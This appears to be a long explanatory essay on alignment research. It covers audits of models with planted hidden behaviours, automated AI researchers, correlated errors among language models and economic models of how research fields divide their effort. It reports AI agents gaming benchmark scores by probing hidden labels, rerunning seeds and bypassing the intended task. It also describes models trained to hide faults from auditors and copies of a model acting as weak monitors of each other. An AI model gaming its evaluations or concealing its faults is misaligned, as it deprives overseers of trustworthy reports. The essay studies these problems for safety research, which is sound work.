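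Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained models either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it, then used one of two methods to teach the models not to confess. This produced 56 models. The agent audited each one 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

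| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all study behaviour in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. A second AI generated many varied inputs for each tool, and without these inputs the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Petri, a separate AI auditor, had already held long conversations with each model. Honesty steering changes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest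 answers.

Tools that use a model's internals were less successful. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

Adding a tool sometimes made a large difference. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in only one of 16 audits of a model that opposed AI regulation. With a sparse autoencoder as well, which splits internal activity into recognisable concepts, it succeeded in eight, because the concepts that appeared included regulation and criticism of government. Automated prefilling and text completion each led to 15 successes. None of the internal tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but with user sampling the investigator succeeded in 15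 of 16 audits on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies.

These results are evidence that varied inputs are valuable, but not that looking inside a model reveals much that the best behavioural tools miss. They may also overstate how well both behavioural and internal tools would work on a naturally misaligned model. Text completion worked especially well on models that had learned from documents, which have the same format as the text it produces, but a fault that arises in ordinary training may leave no such documents to reproduce. Narrow training of this kind also changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may have made the internal tools work better.

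### Why adding evidence can make an investigator worse

The transcripts from Petri lowered the investigator's overall success rate but helped a great deal with some behaviours. When a model tended to agree with users who were wrong, the investigator found the tendency in 17 of 64 audits with chat alone and in 41 with the transcripts. When a model withheld information that might lead to harm to animals, the investigator succeeded in 60 audits with chat alone and in 37 with the transcripts.

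This suggests keeping the two kinds of audit separate and combining the guesses afterwards. The next table shows estimates of how often at least one of two audits would succeed if their results were independent.

| Two separate audits | Agreeing with wrong users | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 46% | over 99% | 73% |
| Both with transcripts | 87% | 82% | 85% |
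| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

One audit of each kind does as well on average as two of the better kind, and the laboratory wouldn't need to know in advance which kind was better. If it had chosen by overall success rates, it would have run two audits with chat alone and done worst. The real figures would probably be somewhat lower, because each set of 64 audits covers four models, some of which were harder to audit than others. Someone would also have to recognise the right answer among twenty guesses instead of ten.

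The investigator did worse with both sources partly because Petri's summaries distracted it. After reading them, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of these audits it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviour. Honesty steering also created false leads, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. A colleague's report could distract human auditors in the same way if they read it before forming their own view.

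In other audits, the investigator had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed concepts about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. This fits Shimi's argument fairly well. A laboratory may gain little from another instrument if nobody reading it would think of the right explanation.

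### When the test model misleads several methods

Behavioural tests and inspections of internals can fail together. In the hardest quarter of AuditBench, where models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. That training targeted what models said, but the internal tools also became less useful. If all these tools had found nothing, an auditor who treated them as independent would have been too confident in that result.

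The way researchers plant a fault can also affect both kinds of evidence. *How to train your model organism* re-examines 80 small models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their original training taught them to answer only "yes" or "no" and damaged their ability to do anything else. When an auditor asked one model to explain a decision, it gave no reason, so the behavioural method failed.

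The researchers then taught new copies of the original model the same rules by a different method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. These copies wrote and reasoned more like the original. The researchers also used the logit lens, which translates activity partway through the network into the words that the model seems to be considering. It tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model's general knowledge and conversation improved more. In another set of 19 models, its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and conversation quality (0.61).

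These results are correlational, and the clear result for the first set concerns only one of the nine tools tested. Still, they suggest that damage from training can hide a fault both from someone who questions a model and from someone who looks inside it. If neither finds anything, the auditor has less reason for confidence than two independent checks would give.

Averaging the trained model's weights with the original model's restores some of the lost ability while keeping much of the planted behaviour. Auditors could then run the same behavioural and internal tools on the trained and averaged models. If both kinds of tool found the planted behaviour only in the averaged model, the damage from training had caused both to miss it in the trained one.

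## Many copies of one AI as researchers

In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said he would expect diminishing returns from copies of himself because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". He attributed the similarity between different companies' language models to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which companies use much the same text. Differences appear, he said, only when each company adds its own reinforcement learning. If he is right, a laboratory gets little variety from more copies of its own model, and perhaps not much more from adding a competitor's.

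AI agents already do enough alignment research for their variety to matter. Agents that propose, run and analyse experiments by themselves are called automated alignment researchers (AARs). In April 2026 Anthropic reported that nine AARs had done 800 hours of research in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In an August study, AARs proposed 1,601 training methods. Running the model behind each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Both studies tested whether copies of one model do better when they work on different ideas, and their results seem to conflict.

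### Nine copies on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem mentioned earlier, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. In the main task, these two models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

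The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent worked separately but could read the others' results on a shared forum and download their code. The agents could submit as many attempts as they wanted to a server that scored them.

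The agents that reached 0.97 had each started from a different research direction. The researchers described these directions as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 454*). One agent's prompt suggested interpretability tools, and another's suggested changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine received no directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this team quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.7. Copies without directions still did much better than the two humans, but a few words of guidance per agent seemed to help a lot.

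To measure idea diversity, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i at that moment. If all nine agents work on one family, H is 0 bits. If they work on nine different families, it is 3.17 bits. If five choose self-training and the other four each choose something different, it is 1.88 bits. The different directions kept the entropy up, while the team without them collapsed onto a few families, especially self-training.

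The main weakness of this comparison is that it had only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team read each other's results, so they don't count as nine independent trials, and some of the difference between the teams could be luck.

The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of training a model to judge it. Some agents worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model with many random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and kept the result that happened to score best.

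Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it found, and the researchers used the chat task for the main runs because it was harder to game. Even there, the agents could score their methods an unlimited number of times and tune them to the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data.

Results on other tasks were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model's score by half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea this way and used a simple method of eliciting the model's preferences, so the idea may have been good but poorly adapted.

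### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to work on, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, power seeking and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes and received the resulting scores.

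Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore gets 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it gets zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

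On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

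The August study also had more success with a production model. Over 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% for alignment. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the 65% came from the automated audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so it is weaker evidence than a gain on a separate test would be.

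Agents working on the same problem mostly used the same training method. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. On jailbreaks, however, they switched partway through from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation, when it began to do better.

Chen and colleagues conclude that how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. Averaged over the ten problems, idea diversity stayed at about half its maximum and drifted down slightly, while the best score so far kept rising. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best score so far can never fall and would have risen whether or not more variety would have helped. The runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, when ideas were slightly more varied, but this doesn't show that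 variety helped, because early gains are usually the easiest.

An experiment on jailbreaks gives better evidence. It compared seven teams with no human ideas, seven whose five agents all started from the same human idea, and seven whose agents started from five different human ideas. The teams with no human ideas finished highest on average, but the differences were within the margin of uncertainty.

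Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a single shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The experiment therefore shows that brief variety didn't help, but it doesn't show what effect lasting variety would have had.

Variety in the tests had a much clearer effect. When a team tried to improve scores on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. In a repeat with three teams of eight agents, each team used a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average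 change on the others was close to zero. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.

### Why the two studies disagree

The table compares April's test of different starting directions with August's experiment on jailbreaks.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a strong model from weak labels | Make a model resist jailbreaks |
| Teams compared | One of each kind, with nine agents | Seven of each kind, with five agents |
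| How agents started differently | Short, vague directions | Detailed human proposals |
| What agents shared | Results and code | Results, code, a ranking and a literature survey |
| Variety after different starts | Lasted | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Large gain | None detected |

Neither study tested why the results differ, so any explanation is an inference from the designs.

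The literature survey could have led the August agents to the same methods. Every agent could read it, and on each problem they mostly chose the approach that dominates published work. But in a sycophancy run without the survey or internet access, the best score was 20.7%, compared with 29.4% in a run with a saved survey but no internet. The survey may have both narrowed the search and improved it. However, each figure comes from a single run, and scores varied more between repeated runs of the same setup than between setups.

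Sharing results can't be the whole explanation, because the April agents also shared results and stayed varied when they had different directions. The August ranking may have encouraged more copying, since every agent could see which method was leading before proposing its next one. Removing both the forum and the ranking lowered the best score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%. This was also a single run, but it suggests that agents benefit from copying each other even if it makes them more alike.

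The kind of starting point seems a more likely cause. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves room for hundreds of experiments, but an agent can test a detailed proposal in a few attempts and move on. Twenty methods is only four per agent, and the extra variety lasted about that long. Wen and colleagues also found in early trials that specific ideas Claude had generated in advance worked much worse than vague directions.

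The human proposals may not have differed much from what the agents would have tried without them. AI judges searched for earlier work and then rated the novelty of ideas from 1 to 100. On sycophancy, the human ideas scored 36 and the agents' winning method scored 39. On power seeking, the human ideas scored 41 and the agents' winning method scored 42. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same basic mechanism.

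The tasks also differed in how many kinds of method worked. In April, several very different methods scored between 0.62 and 0.93, well above the human result of 0.23, and some came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. In August, the choice of training objective made a large difference on sycophancy. Agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, while unrestricted agents closed 26%. When one kind of method is that much better, a team loses little by converging on it quickly.

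If these explanations are right, vague directions should help most on problems with many workable solutions. Researchers could test this by running teams on both tasks with and without vague directions, and with and without the survey and ranking. They would need several teams for each combination, because a single team can do well by luck.

### How similar language models are

Sutskever's explanation implies that models from different companies should make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score of the form

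(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The correction for chance matters because accurate models often agree simply because they are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If two models with that accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and it doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

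One study compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained further to follow instructions. This is some evidence against Sutskever's suggestion that models begin to differ during later training, although the study didn't examine the newer kinds of reinforcement learning separately.

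*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Using models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

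Multiple-choice questions leave little room for originality, so other researchers have studied open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed this description. They asked 15 newer models the same kind of question, and about 80% of the answers mentioned a river. The rest used many different images, including a pickpocket, a sculptor and a glacier. In one set of the original researchers' data, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving.

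They also criticised how the original study measured similarity. The study turned each answer into a list of numbers and counted two answers as very similar if their lists had a similarity score above 0.8, where 1 means identical. About 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed that threshold, even with a setting meant to increase diversity. But 20% to 32% of pairs passed it even when they expressed different ideas, because answers to the same question share a subject and style. The models' answers are still unusually similar, but less so than the original comparison suggested.

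We lack evidence of how similar people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so human writers might often choose that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models with people on two topics for which psychologists already had detailed data. No model had as much conceptual diversity as the human population. Models given alignment training generally had less diversity than similar models trained only to follow instructions. Alignment training may therefore make a model more reliable as an assistant while making a team of its copies less varied.

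None of these studies measures whether models propose similar research. A model that always compares time to a river might still suggest ten different interpretability experiments. The April and August studies provide more direct evidence. They found that agents that weren't given different directions converged on a few methods, at least when they could see each other's results.

### Ways to make AI researchers differ

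The simplest option is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. Patel thought this just produced gibberish. Even if the text stays readable, more random wording doesn't necessarily lead to different ideas.

Changing the prompt is almost as easy. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five generally made the answers more varied on their numerical measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The models mostly repeated their most common idea less often, rather than producing many new ones.

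Giving each research agent a separate direction seems more promising than asking agents in general terms to be original. Separate directions kept the April team working on different families of methods, and they take little time to write. However, as Clark points out, people had to choose the directions. If nine directions come from one researcher, they may share that person's assumptions about what could work.

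A laboratory could also use models from several developers. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that this would give more variety than copies of one model, though less than one might expect from the different brand names. Goel and colleagues found one case where differences between models were clearly associated with better results. When a weak model supervised a strong one, the strong model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy. Because this study trained models on other models' labels and did not test teams of researchers, a direct test would compare mixed and single-model teams with the same budget.

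Like human newcomers, the other models must also be good enough. If a competitor's model is much worse at running experiments, a laboratory could use it to suggest research directions and use its own best model for the experiments.

Sutskever suggested using competition to encourage variety, arguing that agents that can see what everyone else is working on have a reason to try something different. But agents in both studies could see each other's work, and those not given different directions still converged. They had little reason to differ, since the score rewarded a better method even if it was a small change to someone else's. To create the incentive Sutskever described, researchers might reward each agent for solving cases that the rest of the team's methods miss, which would correspond to its marginal value to the team.

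Chen and colleagues also tested a novelty filter. In extra runs on sycophancy and power seeking, agents could train a method only if another model searched the literature and rated the method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The filter raised the novelty of the winning method from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking.

On the benchmarks, the filtered agents did better than the original ones on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. In separate conversations with an automated auditor, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the original, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the original and barely better than the untrained model. These results show that forced novelty can find better methods, but two problems are too few to show how often it does.

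A novelty filter compares each proposal with published work, so all five agents could pass by proposing the same unusual method. A laboratory that wants variety would also need to compare the proposals with each other.

### Why copies are poor checks on each other

Laboratories also use AI to check other AIs' work, and a copy may miss a mistake for the same reason the original made it. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that approved its code.

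Suppose 10% of an agent's results are flawed and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws at random. Then 2% of all results are flawed and pass review. Now suppose the reviewer is a copy of the agent, and half the flaws come from a blind spot they share. The copy misses all of those flaws and 20% of the rest, so 6% of results are flawed and pass. Adding nine more copies as reviewers lowers this only to 5%, even if any one of them can reject a result. With a single reviewer that lacks the blind spot but misses 40% of all flaws, the figure would be 4%.

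Real models seem to favour others that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

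Copies can still be useful reviewers. They can catch random mistakes, such as a typo in code, and a copy told to look for cheating may notice things that the original ignored while trying to improve a score. A monitor in the August study found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and none of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning.

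Still, nobody knows how many attempts the monitor missed, since a copy that didn't classify a trick as cheating wouldn't report it. The hidden benchmarks were a more independent check because they didn't rely on Claude to judge its own methods. Where no such test exists, a laboratory could add a model from another developer as a second reviewer and have people check a random sample of the results that both models accept.

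### Whether cheap volume can replace variety

The strongest argument for using copies is that they are cheap enough to try almost every idea. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to sense in advance which ideas will work. The April agents that weren't given different directions still scored almost three times as high as the humans. At the August prices, an hour of a human researcher's time costs as much as 37 hours of an agent's, not counting the computers used for training.

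Suppose a good method exists and each attempt by a copy has a 0.5% chance of finding it. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them give a 92% chance of success. If variety provides a useful direction that raises the chance per attempt to 5%, 50 attempts give about the same chance. Variety then reduces the number of attempts needed by 90%, but a laboratory with a large budget could run all 500 instead. Running more attempts fails only if the copies would practically never think of the method.

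Making more attempts with copies also has limits, because the attempts aren't independent. The earlier calculation of best results showed that the gains from more attempts shrink quickly when the attempts resemble each other. In another part of the August study, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten alignment failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. The best method came about halfway through, and the next 112 submissions were no better. With a smaller model, however, the best method came only 15 hours before the week ended.

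More attempts also make it easier to mistake luck for progress. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only because of random error, the best score will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Agents can exploit this deliberately. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts in August, agents reran the same model hoping for a luckier score.

Some evidence suggests that the methods with the highest benchmark scores aren't always the best. On deception, the automated auditor gave a middling method an average danger rating of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for the top scorer and 7.5 for the untrained model. On prompt injection, the top scorer's 2.1 was only slightly better than the middling method's 2.5. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods on each problem and treat the result as an open question. But if the pattern holds, most of the later attempts improved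 the benchmark score more than they improved the model's behaviour.

Running many copies of one AI is most useful when their work can be tested quickly and accurately, the test is hard to game, and the copies can find several methods that work. Much of alignment research has no such test. If a laboratory asks a thousand copies whether its next model is safe, their answers may all share the same mistake, and no test score would reveal it.

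## Why research fields converge, and how varied alignment research is

Human researchers also end up working on the same few things, even when each chooses sensibly. If everyone reads the same evidence and picks the approach most likely to work, nobody tries the one that looks slightly worse.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, described this as a possible conflict between what is rational for each scientist and what is best for science. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Their persistence may have been unreasonable given the evidence they had, but it benefited geology.

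### Two methods for one molecule

Kitcher imagined a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or guess at the structure by building models. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and k is how quickly extra people bring it closer to that limit. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that at most one of the methods can work, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two.

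Suppose there are 30 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and k is 0.1 for both.

| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 30 | 0 | 48% |
| A planner picks the best split | 18 | 12 | 63% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 22 | 8 | 61% |

The best number of chemists for the first method is N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k), where N is the total number of chemists. With these values of N and k, putting everyone on X-rays is best only if that method is at least 20 times as promising as building models.

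In the last row, the chemists care only about winning a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 30 use X-rays, each has a 1.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to models alone would have a 2.9% chance, so one switches, and others follow until nobody can gain by switching. Selfish chemists therefore do almost as well as a planner could, and much better than chemists who each pick the method they think most likely to succeed.

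This stops working if a method needs a minimum number of people. Kitcher's other formula gives a method with n people a chance of

p(3n²/M² − 2n³/M³)

until n reaches M, after which more people add nothing. The chance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If M is 10 and everyone starts on X-rays, one chemist who switches has only a 0.8% chance of the prize, compared with 1.7% if she stays. All 30 therefore stay, and the field has a 50% chance of success when any split with at least ten people on each method would give it 80%.

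Kitcher's remedy was for several people to move together, as they can when the head of a laboratory changes direction. In this example, three would be enough, because each would then have a 2.2% chance of the prize. A funder who wants to start a neglected alignment approach might do better to pay for a small team than to give one person a fellowship and hope others join.

However, alignment researchers mostly work for salaries, which employers pay whether or not the research succeeds. A prize for success would draw some researchers to uncrowded methods, because fewer people would share it, but a salary draws them to whatever methods employers have already chosen. Researchers who follow their own interest therefore can't correct an employer's bad choice of method.

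### Credit for being first

Scientists also work for recognition, which under the "priority rule" usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that this rule helps science divide its effort efficiently, even though it seems unfair to someone who finishes equally good work a week later. A scientist who expects little credit on a crowded project has a reason to join a less crowded one, even if that project is less likely to succeed.

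Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists for how much they increase their own project's chance of success. Under Marge, too many people may join the weaker of two projects. If the stronger project has an 80% chance of success and the two are independent, the stronger one also succeeds in four fifths of the cases where the weaker one does, and in those cases the weaker project's success adds little. Under the priority rule, people on the weaker project can't expect full credit for those successes, so fewer of them join it.

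The argument works best when a second success is worth little, as with finding a molecule's structure. In alignment, a second success is often worth more. A second working safeguard can protect people if the first fails, and a second team's result may be the only way to find out that the first team was wrong. Researchers who get credit only for being first have little reason to produce either.

The priority rule rewards speed as well as originality. A team can get the credit by using the same method as everyone else and finishing a month earlier. According to *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, duplicate discoveries naturally result when similar scientists choose similar projects.

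Researchers also need to know which projects are crowded. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one under the Marge scheme. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success, but the hard one needed more people to reach it. The scientists divided themselves well between the projects when each could see what everyone else was doing. When they could see only colleagues within 12 units on a map of 35 by 35, or about 37% of the field, most chose the easy project. When they could see less than about 13% of the field, nobody worked on the hard one.

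This happens because the simulated scientists act as if the colleagues they can't see don't exist. The easy project looks understaffed to each of them, so they all join it. Real researchers would at least guess how many others there are. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that such guesses would be poor, because people mostly know colleagues who do similar work. But someone who sees only her own crowded area might conclude that other areas need her more.

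The errors can go in the other direction in a small field. When Muldoon and Weisberg gave the scientists slightly different beliefs about how easy each project was, too many scientists in groups of 500 still chose the easy project. In a group of 50, about 17% wrongly chose the hard one. The model shows that incomplete information can lead to a bad split, but a funder can't use it to work out which alignment approaches have too few people.

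Credit also depends on who hears about a discovery. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, modelled 100 scientists, most from an established group and 10% from a newer one. In their model, news of a discovery spreads through personal contacts, so better-connected scientists are more likely to get credit when two scientists discover the same thing. New scientists then prefer the research programme in which people like them have received credit.

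The simulated field began with the best possible split, 70 people on one programme and 30 on the other, and quickly moved away from it. This shift may do less harm than it seems to. With the formulas Rubin and Schneider chose, the chance of at least one success is 92.2% at the best split and 91.7% after 20 people move in either direction. The loss would be larger if the smaller programme needed a minimum number of people, or if newcomers with unusual ideas avoided the field because they expected nobody to notice their work.

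### When sharing results makes a field give up too early

Researchers who start with different opinions can come to agree by reading each other's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model using an example of doctors and two drugs.

The doctors know that drug A works half the time. Drug B works slightly more often, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Each round, she gives all her patients the drug she favours, then uses Bayes' theorem to update her belief on her results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. If every doctor comes to favour A, nobody collects any more data on B, so they never correct the mistake.

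Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees all the results with groups arranged in a circle, where each doctor sees only her own and her two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the wrong drug. Everyone in a fully connected group sees a run of bad luck with B at once, but some doctors in a circle don't see it and keep using B long enough for better results to appear.

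Zollman had assumed that B worked 50.1% of the time and that each doctor treated 1,000 patients per round. With such a small difference, B will seem worse than A in about 46% of rounds by chance. If B worked 52.5% of the time, this would happen in only about 5% of rounds, so bad luck would rarely mislead anyone for long.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of parameter values. With ten doctors, the circle's advantage was below 2% when B worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as the number of doctors or patients grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rate, circles always chose the right drug and fully connected groups chose it 99.12% of the time, but circles took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for fully connected groups.

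Limiting communication therefore helps only when the group is small, each person has little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Some theoretical alignment research may fit, since a handful of people work on each idea and nobody can run a thousand trials of it. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues point to better remedies than limiting communication. Researchers can continue to explore an option that looks worse, or agree on how much evidence they need before abandoning it. They can then benefit from each other's data without giving up on an option too soon.

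In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the option they currently think is worse. When they do this often enough, a fully connected group does better than a circle. Sharing results is harmful mainly when nobody keeps testing an unpopular option.

The history of stomach ulcers shows how much a single influential result can set back a field. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then stopped looking for a bacterial cause. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established in the 1980s that bacteria cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize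 for it in 2005.

Palmer's mistake came from his stain, rather than from bad luck as in the model. The stain doesn't show these bacteria well, so a thousand more biopsies with it would probably have given the same answer. The field needed someone to try a different stain. Similarly, an alignment laboratory should be slow to abandon an approach because of one large negative result, especially if every test of the approach used the same kind of model or the same benchmark.

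Keeping unpopular options open also has a downside. Zollman found that if agents start with extreme beliefs and see few results, they may never agree on the better option. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that the mechanisms that create variety can do harm when they keep a field from quickly adopting a theory that works. For example, if someone finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, alignment researchers who keep defending weaker methods for ten years will delay its use.

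### Whether AI tools narrow what scientists study

Scientists' growing use of AI may create another conflict between individual and collective interests. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that had used AI methods.

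Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. A scientist therefore has good reason to use AI even if it narrows her field.

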